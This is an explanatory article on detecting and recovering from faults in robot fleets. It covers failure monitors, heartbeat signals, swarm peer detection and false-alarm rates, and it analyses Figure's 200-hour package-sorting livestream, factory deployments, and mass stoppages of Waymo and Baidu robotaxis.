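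Bhardwaj and colleagues compared several monitors on 600 simulated attempts, half of them failures. The table shows the share of failures each monitor detected when 5% of successful attempts caused a false alarm. Robometer is a separate 4-billion-parameter model that judges progress from video.

| Monitor | Trained on failures | Detected by halfway | Detected by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | No | 19% | 64% |
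| *SAFE*, judging each moment separately | Yes | 8% | 77% |
| *SAFE*, with a memory of earlier moments | Yes | 37% | 72% |
| Robometer, fine-tuned for these tasks | Yes | 34% | 72% |

The halfway figures matter more, because a simple timer can detect an unfinished task at the end. Halfway through, even the best monitor missed almost two-thirds of the failures, though some attempts may not yet have gone wrong.

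The ranking changed on a physical arm. On tasks left out of the monitors' training, the progress probe gave a failing moment a higher score than a normal one 81% of the time, compared with 69% for FAIL-Detect's best method and 60% for the better version of *SAFE*. The comparison covered only 120 attempts across six tasks, too few to settle which method is best, but it shows that a good result in simulation may not carry over to a physical robot.

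None of these tests involved a robot waiting for a teammate. A robot that correctly pauses until its partner has gripped a basket falls behind the usual schedule, so a progress monitor could flag the pause as a failure. Training the monitor on attempts with late partners might help.

A general vision-language model can also monitor the camera images and assess whether the task is progressing, as in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026). It might detect that a robot has not followed its instruction. But the models in that study ran on remote servers, so a robot that lost its network connection would also lose this monitoring.

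### Choosing a response

Each response to a fault relies on assumptions about what has gone wrong:

| Response | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Retry | The failure was bad luck, and the object is still within reach |
| Automatic reset | The policy works from its starting position, and the robot can return there safely |
| Reduced operation | The robot has identified the faulty part, and the rest of it works |
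| Withdrawal to maintenance | The robot can still travel, and somebody or something can repair it |
| Stop | Standing still is safe and does not block other robots |

Retrying works well against chance failures. If a good gripper drops one package in ten, it will drop two in a row only 1% of the time. Repeated failures also provide evidence about the cause. If one robot in 100 has a gripper that always fails, a robot that fails three times in a row has a 91% chance of having the bad gripper, up from 1%, and should stop retrying.

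In an automatic reset, the robot abandons its attempt, returns to a known position, clears any record of recent actions that might influence the policy, and starts again. This suits learned policies because their training demonstrations usually start from positions similar to the reset position. The robot also doesn't need to diagnose what went wrong. Figure's chief executive described such a mechanism during the company's package-sorting livestream, according to Glitchwire (2026). The mechanism starts when a robot gets stuck or the policy "goes out of distribution", meaning that the situation is too unlike its training data.

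A reset can't fix a worn joint or remove a package jammed in the conveyor, so the robot may keep resetting and running into the same problem, which is a livelock. A fleet should therefore count each robot's resets. A robot that used to reset twice a day and now resets twenty times may have a hardware fault that the resets are hiding. Comparing the count across robots would show whether the cause is the robot or the station.

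Reduced operation might mean moving slowly, carrying lighter loads or using one arm. The robot's teammates then need to be told its new limits, or infer them from its movements as Ye and colleagues' helper did. If the diagnosis is wrong, the robot may put more strain on the failing part.

Withdrawal works best before the fault becomes serious. Glitchwire reports that a Figure robot with a hardware or software problem walks to maintenance by itself and another takes its place. A robot can't do this if the problem is in a leg or its walking software, so the fleet also needs a way to retrieve robots that can't move.

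A robot should stop when it can no longer rely on the information it needs to recover. *ActFovea* (2026) checks whether changes in a VLA's camera images match the robot's movements. If the arm has moved 10 centimetres but the image is unchanged, the camera feed may have frozen. When the system can correct a disturbance, it tests the resulting actions before the robot continues. When the images are too old to correct for the disturbance, it runs a limited shutdown procedure, as it did in every trial with frozen images.

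### What a robot can't report about itself

Self-diagnosis has limits because a fault can corrupt the evidence a robot would use to detect it. If a camera freezes on an ordinary scene, for example, a monitor that looks for unfamiliar images will not detect the fault.

Joint sensors can mislead a robot in the same way. Suppose a position sensor sticks at 30 degrees while the controller is trying to reach 40. The controller increases the current, the reading does not change, and the residuals suggest a jammed joint, although the arm is moving too far. A second position sensor would reveal a disagreement but not which sensor was wrong. A third would allow a majority vote, as long as the same fault did not affect two of them.

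Some faults also disable the computer that runs the diagnosis. Tarapore and colleagues note that a robot usually can't detect its own power supply or processor failure, because the failure shuts it down completely. Teammates can provide an independent check when a robot is too damaged to report a fault, or when its report may be false.

### Missing heartbeats

The simplest form of peer detection is the heartbeat, a signal that each robot repeats to show it is working. If the signal stops, the others assume a fault. The failed robot does not have to do anything, so this method is useful for failures that self-diagnosis can't report.

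Christensen, O'Grady and Dorigo (2009) based a heartbeat signal on fireflies that flash in unison. Each robot flashes its lights at regular intervals and adjusts its timing when it sees a neighbour flash, until the whole group flashes together. In typical schemes of this kind, a robot flashes when an internal counter reaches its limit, and each flash it sees moves the counter forward. Once synchronised, the robots can detect a neighbour that fails to flash when expected. According to *From Fireflies to Fault Tolerant Swarms of Robots*, a summary by the researchers' laboratory, IRIDIA in Brussels, the method detected failed robots correctly and promptly in simulation and on physical robots.

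A robot that detects its own fault can also stop flashing on purpose, as IRIDIA's *Fault Detection in Autonomous Robots* explains. Its teammates then respond as they would if it had failed completely. The missing flashes don't reveal the cause, however, and *Resilient robot teams* (2022), a review of detection methods, notes that synchronised flashing does not extend easily to diagnosis.

How long the others should wait depends on how often they miss a signal for harmless reasons. Suppose 100 robots each send one heartbeat a second and their teammates miss 1% of these heartbeats at random. Treating every miss as a fault would cause about one false alarm a second. Waiting for three misses in a row would reduce false alarms to about one every three hours, and waiting for five would reduce them to about one every three years. A shelf that blocks the light for ten seconds would still cause an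 alarm, so the robots also need to know when they should be able to see each other.

Heartbeats don't detect a robot that keeps signalling but no longer works. Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka (2025) point out in *Bugs with Features* that a robot can continue broadcasting after it has stopped moving. In a group that moves together, the stopped robot's neighbours may keep trying to stay near it and hold up everyone else. To catch this fault, the robots have to watch what their teammates do.

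### Behaviour unlike the group's

Tarapore and colleagues simulated robots that looked for teammates behaving differently from the rest. Each robot described each neighbour with six yes-or-no features, giving 64 possible descriptions. Two features recorded whether the neighbour had other robots close by or slightly farther away, two whether it was moving and whether it was changing direction, and two whether it turned when others were near and when they were not. A program modelled on the immune system learned to accept common descriptions and flag rare ones, and the robots then voted on which teammates were faulty.

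The method needs no model of correct behaviour, so it can adapt when the group changes tasks. The robots must exchange messages to share their observations and votes. The method also relies partly on each robot's report of how sharply it is turning. The observers check this report against the distance they see the robot travel, so that a robot whose wheels are spinning in place isn't mistaken for one that is moving.

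In each test, one of 20 robots had a fault. When all the robots were doing the same task, the group identified robots with motor faults, or with proximity sensors that gave high or random readings, about 89% of the time. It identified a robot whose proximity sensors always read zero only 55% of the time, because healthy neighbours moved out of that robot's way and hid the problem.

A fault in the sensor that robots use to locate each other was harder still to detect. When the robots were searching for resources and carrying them home, the group noticed it only 1% of the time, because they rarely used that sensor. Peers can't see a fault that doesn't affect behaviour, even if it will matter in the next task. A robot would have to test such parts itself.

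The group accepted healthy robots 97% to 99% of the time. Some of its mistakes came from where robots had started. In two trials of robots moving as a flock, between one and five robots took 40 to 120 seconds to find the others, which had all begun flocking within 30 seconds. The group flagged the latecomers because they were behaving differently, although nothing was wrong with them. In a warehouse, the only robot working in a distant aisle could be flagged for the same reason.

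Taking account of robots' locations should help teammates detect faults. *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025) trains a neural network to estimate how likely a robot's movement is, given how the team is spread across its working area, in order to find robots that work against the team. The same approach could distinguish a lone robot doing its job from one that is lost.

Shefi and colleagues address a different source of error. A moving robot has trouble judging a neighbour's speed from camera images, because its own motion changes how the neighbour appears to move. Their simulated robots, inspired by locusts, therefore pause from time to time to watch the others and flag any that are not keeping up. A pausing robot can look broken to its teammates, so the pauses have to be short. The robots also respond to flagged neighbours partly at random, which limits the harm when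 a flag is wrong.

Output can be easier to compare than movement. Tarapore and colleagues describe an earlier system in which robots exchange records of their own performance and look for outliers. Robots on a sorting line could compare packages per hour, although a robot that received more of the awkward packages might look faulty. Comparing a robot with its group also assumes that most of the group is working properly. O'Keeffe notes that such methods have trouble with faults that affect the majority, and when all the robots wear out together, the standard of normal behaviour declines with them.

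### When most alarms are false

A detector can be accurate and still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Take a fleet of 100 robots in which each develops a fault once every 500 hours on average. An hourly check catches 95% of faults and wrongly flags 1% of healthy robots. Every hour, the fleet can expect:

- 100/500 = 0.2 new faults, of which the check catches 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19;
- about 100 × 0.01 = 1.0 false alarms.

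Only about 16% of the alarms (0.19/1.19) are real, because faults are so rare that even a small error rate among the many healthy robots produces more false alarms than there are real ones.

The same arithmetic applies to monitors for learned policies. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' simulations, one version of *SAFE* caught 77% of failures and raised false alarms on 5% of successful attempts. Half the attempts were failures, so about 94% of its alarms were real. If the policy failed only once in 100 attempts, about 13% of the alarms would be real. At that failure rate, a robot that sorted a package every three seconds would have about 60 false alarms an hour.

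A person reviewing alarms could inspect the robots and dismiss false alarms, as long as there weren't too many to check properly. Without that person, every alarm triggers a response. If each alarm sent a robot to maintenance for eight hours, an average of 9.5 robots would be absent at any time. Eight of those would be healthy, so the fleet would need eight spare robots to cover its false alarms.

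A second check before withdrawing a robot would remove most of this waste. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first, the fleet would catch 0.18 faults an hour with only 0.01 false alarms, and 95% of the confirmed alarms would be real. However, the two checks together would miss about 10% of faults instead of 5%. Repeating the same check is unlikely to give independent errors, because a healthy robot in a distant aisle will look just as odd the second time. A different test, such as moving each joint through a set routine, is more likely to produce different errors.

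The fleet does not need to confirm every alarm before acting. If 16% of alarms are real, responding is worthwhile when ignoring a real fault would be more than about five times as bad as responding to a false alarm. A ten-second reset could easily meet that condition, but eight hours in maintenance often would not. A battery overheating alarm justifies an immediate response even if most such alarms are false.

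A technician who finds nothing wrong with a robot can report that the alarm threshold is too sensitive, but a fleet without technicians may never identify its false alarms. It could run a standard test on every robot it withdraws from service and record the result. To estimate how many faults its checks miss, it would also have to test some robots that had raised no alarm.

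## What a 200-hour unattended run showed

From 13 to 21 May 2026, Figure AI livestreamed its Figure 03 humanoids sorting packages. The run combined battery rotation, automatic resets and withdrawal to maintenance. According to Glitchwire, the roboticist Scott Walter had argued that humanoids would have "limited utility" until they could match human speed and work eight hours without intervention, and Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, responded by promising a livestream the next day. Adcock said the first eight hours passed without a failure, and Figure kept the robots running. They handled 249,560 packages in 200 hours, according to heise online.

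One robot worked at a time. Packages slid down a metal chute, and the robot had to find the barcode, pick up the package and lay it barcode-down on a conveyor belt. According to techAU's *Figure’s fleet of Humanoid Robots just sorted 80,000 packages in 64 hours*, the packages were a mix of plastic mailers and cardboard boxes, and the belt carried them back to the chute. The total therefore counts every time a robot handled a package, including repeats. If the loop held 250 packages, each one came round about 1,000 times.

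Adcock says each robot ran the Helix-02 model on its own computers, with no cloud connection. A battery lasts about four hours, so 200 hours required at least 50 shifts at the belt, or 67 if the robots left after three hours to keep some charge. When a networked replacement arrived, it paused for a couple of seconds to look over the packages, then continued the work. The robot it relieved went to a wireless charger.

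The robots did not slow down noticeably during the run. According to OODA Loop's *Figure AI’s humanoid robots sort 88,000 packages in 72 hours*, they had handled 88,000 packages after roughly 72 hours, or about 1,220 an hour. They averaged about 1,260 an hour over the remaining 128 hours.

Figure also held a ten-hour contest between its robots and an intern. The intern won narrowly, with 12,924 packages to 12,732, or one every 2.79 seconds to one every 2.83. InfoCity's *Человекоподобные роботы Figure AI отработали более суток в режиме непрерывной автономности* (2026) gives slightly different totals, describes a team of interns, and reports that the human side took a 30-minute meal break and two 10-minute breaks. The published averages include those 50 minutes. Without them, the human side took about 2.55 seconds per package and was about 11% faster than the robots, so the result was close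 because the robots didn't stop for breaks.

### What counted as a failure

Adcock reported no failures, but the robots made visible mistakes. heise online mentions a package dropped on the floor and others badly placed on the belt. Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* reports that Ayanna Howard, a roboticist at Ohio State University, saw packages with the barcode facing the wrong way and one that a robot knocked off the conveyor. techAU's writer saw robots miss a grasp and try again, but thought that every package left the station with its label facing down, which Howard's observations contradict. Probably few people watched enough of the stream to know how common such errors were.

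Some reports avoid the contradiction by counting only hardware failures. heise online opens with "200 hours without a hardware problem", and Human Progress quotes a report that there was not a single hardware failure. OODA Loop wrote during the run that the stream would continue until a robot physically broke down. This definition excludes task errors, such as placing a barcode face up, however often they occur.

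Figure used clearer measures in an earlier project at a BMW car factory. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* defines an intervention as any occasion when a person must pause or reset the robot, and the company measured placement accuracy separately. Even this definition leaves out a person who picks packages up off the floor or repairs a robot in the next room. A better measure for an unattended fleet would count anything a person has to do, on site or remotely, to keep the work going.

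Four separate counts would describe a run like this much better than a single claim of no failures:

| Count | What it includes | What is public about the 200 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Task errors | Dropped packages, barcodes facing the wrong way | Viewers saw some; no total |
| Self-recovered stops | Automatic resets, repeated grasps | Adcock said resets happened occasionally; no total |
| Robot replacements | Changes for charging and, listed separately, for faults | At least 49 changes for charging, judging by battery life; no total for faults |
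| Human interventions | Any help the work needed, including repairs | Figure says nobody controlled the robots; no record of other help |

The rate of task errors alone could have varied widely without changing the headline result. In an earlier one-hour demonstration with the previous model, the robot took 4.3 seconds per package and presented about 95% of barcodes correctly, according to company figures quoted in the newsletter Superintelligence. If the robots had still been 95% accurate in May, they would have misplaced about 12,500 packages, compared with about 250 at 99.9%. Misplaced packages went back to the chute on Figure's loop, but in a real depot a scanner under the belt would miss their barcodes and somebody would have to deal with them.

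The number of replacements is also unclear, because reports name different robots. After a day, Glitchwire listed Bob, Frank and Gary. After 64 hours, techAU listed Frank, Rose, Jim and Bob. heise online's account of the whole run mentions three robots, Bob, Jim and Rose. Figure may have rotated a larger group from the start or moved the name tags around, or a robot may have left for maintenance and never come back. A count of such departures would show how much the spare robots contributed to the result.

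### What 200 hours without a failure can prove

Suppose the station really had no failures, by some fixed definition. If failures are independent and happen at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is

P(no failures) = e^(−λT).

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this probability to 5% and solve for λ. The answer is ln 20 / T, or about 3/T. For 200 hours, that is 0.015 failures an hour, or one every 67 hours. This is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it, and the true rate could be much lower. The formula gives these chances of a clean run:

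| If the station really failed once every | Chance of 200 hours without a failure |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | 0.02% |
| 67 hours | 5% |
| 168 hours (a week) | 30% |
| 1,000 hours | 82% |

The run therefore rules out daily failures at a station, but not weekly ones. A weekly failure might be tolerable on a single conveyor, but a warehouse with 20 stations that each failed every 67 hours would have about seven failures a day, and somebody would have to be there to fix any that the robots could not. To show with the same confidence that a station fails less than once in 1,000 hours, Figure would need about 3,000 hours without a failure, either 125 days at one station or 200 hours at each of 15.

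The bound is also sensitive to small omissions. One failure in 200 hours instead of none would raise it to about 4.74/200, or one failure every 42 hours. The bound applies only to events that didn't happen during the run, so it isn't useful for dropped packages or resets, which did.

Both assumptions behind the formula are doubtful. Worn parts fail more often, so the rate probably rises as robots age. Because the robots took turns, each would have worked for only about 67 hours if there were three, or 40 if there were five. That is too short to reveal a joint that typically wears out after 500 hours. Failures may also come in clusters, for example when an awkward package keeps returning on the loop.

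The bound holds even though Figure kept extending the test, because a failure at any point would have ended the clean record. It would be weaker if Figure had made other attempts and not reported them. A station that fails once every 67 hours on average has a 5% chance of a clean 200-hour run, but a 40% chance of at least one in ten attempts. Adcock announced this run the day before it began, so Figure could not have picked it from several public attempts, though it may have rehearsed in private.

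### Was anyone steering the robots?

The viewers who suspected hidden remote operators had noticed one robot apparently touching its head, TechRadar reports, and took this as a sign that an operator was wearing a virtual-reality headset. Tesla had used remote operators at its We, Robot event in October 2024, where they controlled some of what its Optimus humanoids did while serving drinks and talking to guests. Tesla did not explain this during the presentation, according to Dir.bg's *Figure отговори на критиките на Мъск с 41-секунден тест на хуманоиден робот*.

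Investors value Figure at $39 billion and the company uses demonstrations to attract customers, so TechRadar's reporter is too generous in arguing that it has no reason to lie. Adcock's public statements have also overstated the facts before. In February 2025, he wrote that Figure had "a fleet of robots" performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune that only one robot was working there at any time, and that it was practising outside production hours.

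The public live stream counts in Figure's favour. A company can film a two-minute task many times and publish the best attempt, but it can't do that with an eight-day live broadcast, and viewers saw the robots fumble. Remote operators would also have had to work through a headset for hours, nearly as fast as the intern worked by hand. Secret remote control is therefore unlikely, though operators could have taken shifts, and the video doesn't show where the robots' commands came from.

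An independent observer could have tested the claim that the robot ran entirely on its own computers by cutting its network connection for an hour while it worked, since a remotely steered robot would have stopped sorting packages. But Figure held the run at its San Jose headquarters, and the package total and the claim of no failures both come from the company.

Even if nobody steered the robots, they did only one part of a warehouse job. Howard was impressed by the length of the run but said the robots still looked more like a "science project" than something ready for a logistics centre, where they would also have to handle exceptions. Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) also describes a significant gap between recent humanoid demonstrations and proof that the robots can work reliably in the real world.

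People were also nearby during the run. techAU describes an employee stepping within a robot's reach to stick a name tag on it while it worked. The employee wasn't helping with the task, but this means the station was unattended only in the sense that it wasn't supposed to need anyone.

### Records from customers' factories

Figure's work at BMW provides a longer record under more realistic conditions. In 2025, its previous model, Figure 02, loaded sheet-metal parts for welding at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure says the deployment lasted 11 months and BMW Group says ten, but both report more than 90,000 parts loaded and about 1,250 hours of operation. Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that two robots did the work. Fortune's account suggests they rarely, if ever, worked together, since BMW described a single robot doing a single task.

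Each robot had to place each part within 5 millimetres of its target. Figure aimed to place all three parts of a set correctly in more than 99% of cycles, complete each cycle in 84 seconds and have no interventions in any shift. It published these targets but not the results. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts make 30,000 cycles, so the robots ran for an average of 150 seconds per cycle. They may have spent the extra time waiting for the production line, or some cycles may have been slow or failed. Figure's account refers to "every intervention logged", which suggests there were some.

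Hardware also failed, most often in the forearm, where a circuit board passed signals between the main computer and the wrist motors. Figure removed the board and the moving cables around it when it designed Figure 03. Weak points like this can take hundreds of hours to appear, so 200 clean hours from a newer model are only limited evidence that it is reliable.

Figure 03 has since started work at Spartanburg. Torka says in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* that it will take unsorted components from large containers and arrange them in a trolley for the assembly line. Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* describes the robot adjusting its feet as it places parts and pulling the loaded cart, but gives no running time, error rate or number of interventions.

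Agility Robotics has worked with paying customers for longer than Figure has. Asked about Figure's livestream, Agility cofounder Jonathan Hurst replied, "Congratulations. We did that two years ago," according to Humanoid Guide. He was referring to Agility's robot Digit, which has worked for Amazon, the parts maker Schaeffler and the logistics company GXO. Working for customers is better evidence of usefulness than sorting the same packages in a loop. But Hurst didn't say how long Digit had run or how often people had intervened, so his reply does not show that Digit has worked for as long without help.

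### Later runs by other companies

The closest comparison since May comes from the Chinese company AGIBOT, whose G2 robots load tablets into testing equipment at a Longcheer factory in Nanchang. In April, one robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, according to CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026). The same calculation as before gives an upper bound on the error rate of 3/2,283, or about one error in 760 tasks. That month AGIBOT (2026) also reported more than 140 hours of cumulative operation, with less than 4% of the time lost to stoppages. It described "minimal human intervention" but did not quantify it.

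In June, several G2 robots worked on the same factory's production lines during a six-day livestream. AGIBOT (2026) reports more than 64 hours of operation and 64,828 tasks with a 99.99% success rate, which implies about six failures. A robot with this error rate would complete a shift of 2,283 tasks without a mistake about 80% of the time, so the clean shift in April is compatible with the failures in June. The June result is more informative than a claim of zero failures because AGIBOT gave a task count and acknowledged some errors.

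OKdiario's *China pone robots a trabajar durante 6 días consecutivos* notes that the robots did not work around the clock, and that there are still no outside data on how they affect costs and errors. Another AGIBOT release puts the livestream at about 100 cumulative hours, without explaining the difference.

Two runs in November 2026 were shorter. In one, Xiaomi showed humanoids sorting car parts for eight hours at its electric vehicle factory and said the robots corrected problems without human help. Maxam (2026) reports in *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* that the company did not publish the number of parts or the success rate. In July, Xiaomi had reported a 98% success rate for its factory robots, up from 90.2% in March.

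AGIBOT also put six robots to work for 24 hours in a Shanghai convenience store, where they completed 1,730 tasks. TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026) reports that two of the six failed the assessment. One was too slow to keep the shelves stocked. The other, a cleaning robot, came across a full rubbish bin during the night, left its planned route and ran out of the store. TechSpot notes that the report on the run does not specify whether any robot needed human assistance.

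## Faults that hit many robots at once

A faulty robot could leave Figure's conveyor because another was ready to take over. This works only if the replacement doesn't have the same fault. In a common-cause failure, one cause disables several robots at about the same time, so spare robots give little protection.

Suppose a fleet has ten robots, each with a 1% chance of failing during a shift, and can lose two of them without stopping. If the failures are independent, the chance that three or more robots fail is

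P = Σ C(10, i) × 0.01^i × 0.99^(10 − i), summed from i = 3 to i = 10,

where C(10, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots out of ten. Nearly all of the total comes from exactly three failures. There are 120 possible trios, and each has a chance of 0.01³ × 0.99⁷ of being the three that fail. The total is about 0.011%, so a fleet working three shifts a day would stop about once in eight years.

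Now suppose a tenth of that 1% comes from a shared cause that stops all ten robots, such as a network failure. Each robot still fails in about 1% of shifts, but the shared cause alone stops the fleet in 0.1% of them. Independent failures add about 0.008%, which brings the total to about 0.11%. The fleet would now stop about once in ten months. Extra spares hardly change this:

| Robots the fleet can lose | Chance of stopping, all faults independent | Chance of stopping, a tenth of faults shared |
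|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6% | 8.7% |
| 1 | 0.43% | 0.45% |
| 2 | 0.011% | 0.108% |
| 3 | 0.0002% | 0.100% |

A fleet with no spares does slightly better when some faults are shared, because several failures then happen in the same shift rather than being spread across several. With two or more spares, nearly all the remaining risk comes from shared faults.

An operator who counted each robot's failures separately would find a failure rate of about 1% in both cases. The cases differ only in the timing of the failures, and shared failures are too rare to measure quickly. To show with 95% confidence that they happen in fewer than 0.1% of shifts, the operator would need about 3,000 shifts without one, by the same calculation as for Figure's 200 hours. At three shifts a day, that would take nearly three years, during which any software update could introduce a new cause of shared failures.

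### Where shared faults come from

Robots that run copies of one network tend to make the same mistakes. Shared weights helped the CHORUS robots respond to each other, but they also mean that an unfamiliar input can make the whole fleet fail. If a customer switches to a shiny wrapping that the network can't recognise, every robot on the line may fail to pick up the packages, and so may every replacement. Waymo issued a software recall for a fault of this kind in December 2025, after some of its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. A fleet could run a different network on some of its robots, but networks that started from the same pretrained model may fail on the same inputs.

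A bad update can put a new fault into every robot overnight. Operators can limit the damage by updating a few robots first. Suppose an update causes a failure once in every 100 robot-hours on average. Testing it on one robot for a day has a 21% chance of revealing the fault, while testing it on two robots for a week has a 97% chance. Even a long test won't reveal a fault if its trigger never occurs during the test. Robots that work together should get the update at the same time, so that they don't misread each other.

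Robots can also lose something they all depend on. If a warehouse network fails, every robot that gets its jobs over it stops receiving them. A positioning fault may be harder to notice. If someone moves the floor markers the robots navigate by, all the robots will make the same error, and comparing their positions with each other won't reveal it.

An outside event, such as a flood or a power cut, can trigger several of these problems at once. The best-documented cases involve robotaxis, because their failures happen on public streets.

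### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car first requests a remote worker's confirmation that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer.

In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) says its cars had no notable trouble with the dark traffic lights for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m. it began returning cars to the depot because some of its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the number of confirmation requests rose far above normal, and answers took longer. Some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

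Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people retrieved the cars in the rest. Waymo notes that not all the stops happened at dark traffic lights. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to have confused stops with cars.

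The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. They had worked in smaller power cuts, but this time too many cars needed the same remote staff at once.

A small excess of requests can cause long delays. Suppose a team can answer 20 requests a minute. If 15 arrive each minute, most cars get a quick answer, but if 25 arrive, the backlog grows by five every minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting and the next one will wait five minutes. Each waiting car can also hold up the traffic behind it, including other robotaxis. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

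The city had trouble reaching Waymo too. Its emergency managers made 31 calls to the company's hotline for first responders, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks and that cars may have lost contact with their remote staff. In its filing, Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests. An earthquake could cause both problems and also damage the roads. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators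 should require companies to prove they can handle an earthquake.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in these requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there need less confirmation. These changes should help in the next power cut, but they won't help with a shared fault unrelated to traffic lights.

### Two stoppages in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on the streets of Wuhan. Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). One passenger's screen showed a message that staff should arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. Police reported no injuries, though Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis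 Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) mentions minor collisions.

Police blamed a "system malfunction" without giving details. Industry analysts suggested that a fault in cloud communication or in the cars' software had triggered a "safe stop", according to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026). If so, the cars stopped as designed. That may be reasonable for one faulty car, but when 100 cars stop at once, they can block a city's roads, and there can be too few staff to reach everyone.

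Four weeks later, Baidu still had not commented on the cause, and Chinese regulators had suspended new permits for autonomous driving, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Until Baidu explains what happened, other operators can't check whether their own fleets have the same weakness.

Waymo had another mass stoppage in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. Dozens of its cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Popa's *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (2026) reports that one car drove over a lit firework and caught fire. If every vehicle keeps only enough energy in reserve for an ordinary delay, such as a 12-minute wait, a two-hour jam may leave all of them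 short of power.

### When one robot holds back the group

One robot's fault can also stop healthy teammates. Bjerknes and Winfield tested this in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* with ten small wheeled robots that had to move as a group towards an infrared beacon. Each robot could sense whether the beacon's light was reaching it, but not the beacon's direction. Robots in the light kept slightly farther from their neighbours than robots in shadow did, which gradually moved the whole group towards the beacon. A robot that hadn't needed to avoid a neighbour for 2.5 seconds turned back towards the group. The method needed at least five robots to work.

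A completely dead robot was just an obstacle. A robot whose motors had failed was worse, because it stood still but kept sending the infrared signals that attracted its neighbours. Bjerknes and Winfield ran each case ten times and measured how long the group took to get clear of the failed robots:

| Failure | Average time to get clear |
|---|---|
| None (time to cover the same distance) | 328 seconds |
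| One robot completely dead | 387 seconds |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 seconds |
| One robot with dead motors only | 879 seconds |
| Two robots with dead motors only | 1,279 seconds |

In the last case, the group reached the beacon in only six of the ten runs and left up to three healthy robots behind with the failed ones. A robot that detects a motor failure should therefore switch off the signals that attract its teammates, so they treat it as an obstacle.

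Adding robots can make this problem worse. In a group of N robots, the speed falls in proportion to √N and the width grows in proportion to √N. The time to get clear of a robot with dead motors therefore grows in proportion to N:

t = 87.9 × N seconds.

Bjerknes and Winfield assumed that a group could cope if no more than 10% of its robots had failed, and that each robot failed once every eight hours on average. A group of 40 needs about 59 minutes to get clear of one failed robot. In that time, each robot has about an 11.5% chance of failing, so the group will often exceed the 10% limit before it recovers. In their model, the group's reliability is only 0.5. A group can reach a reliability of 0.9 with up to 20 robots, or with up to 70 if each robot fails only once every 24 hours on average.

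The exact sizes are uncertain because the 10% limit comes from tests with ten robots, the failure rate comes from a study of other robots, and the model assumes that every failure is of the worst kind. Robots at separate conveyors would not hold each other back like this. But the experiment shows that a larger group is not automatically more reliable, even when all its faults are independent.

Repairing robots early may help. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) tested a method that deals with gradual faults before they hinder the swarm. In almost all the cases tested, it performed as well as or better than waiting for a failure.

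### Robots that send wrong data

A robot that keeps working but sends wrong data can do more harm than one that stops. Researchers call such a robot Byzantine, whether it is faulty or hostile. A single Byzantine robot can disrupt the coordination of an entire swarm, according to *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023). *Swarm Oracle* (2025) explains that designers often treat faults and sabotage alike because a robot with a dirty sensor may send the same readings as one trying to mislead the others.

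Suppose ten robots estimate what share of a floor is white, and the true answer is 25%. If nine report 25% and one reports 0%, the average is 22.5%. If the tenth robot instead reports 1,000% and nothing rejects that value, the average is 122.5%. The median is 25% in both cases, and it stays there as long as most robots report correctly.

Agreeing on a joint action is harder, because a Byzantine robot can tell different teammates different things. Suppose robots A, B and C must all go or all stay. A tells B to go, but C tells B that A said to stay. B can't tell whether A sent conflicting messages or C is misreporting A's message. Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved in 1982 that, under these conditions, n robots can reach agreement despite f Byzantine ones only if

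n ≥ 3f + 1.

Four robots can therefore tolerate one Byzantine member, and ten can tolerate three.

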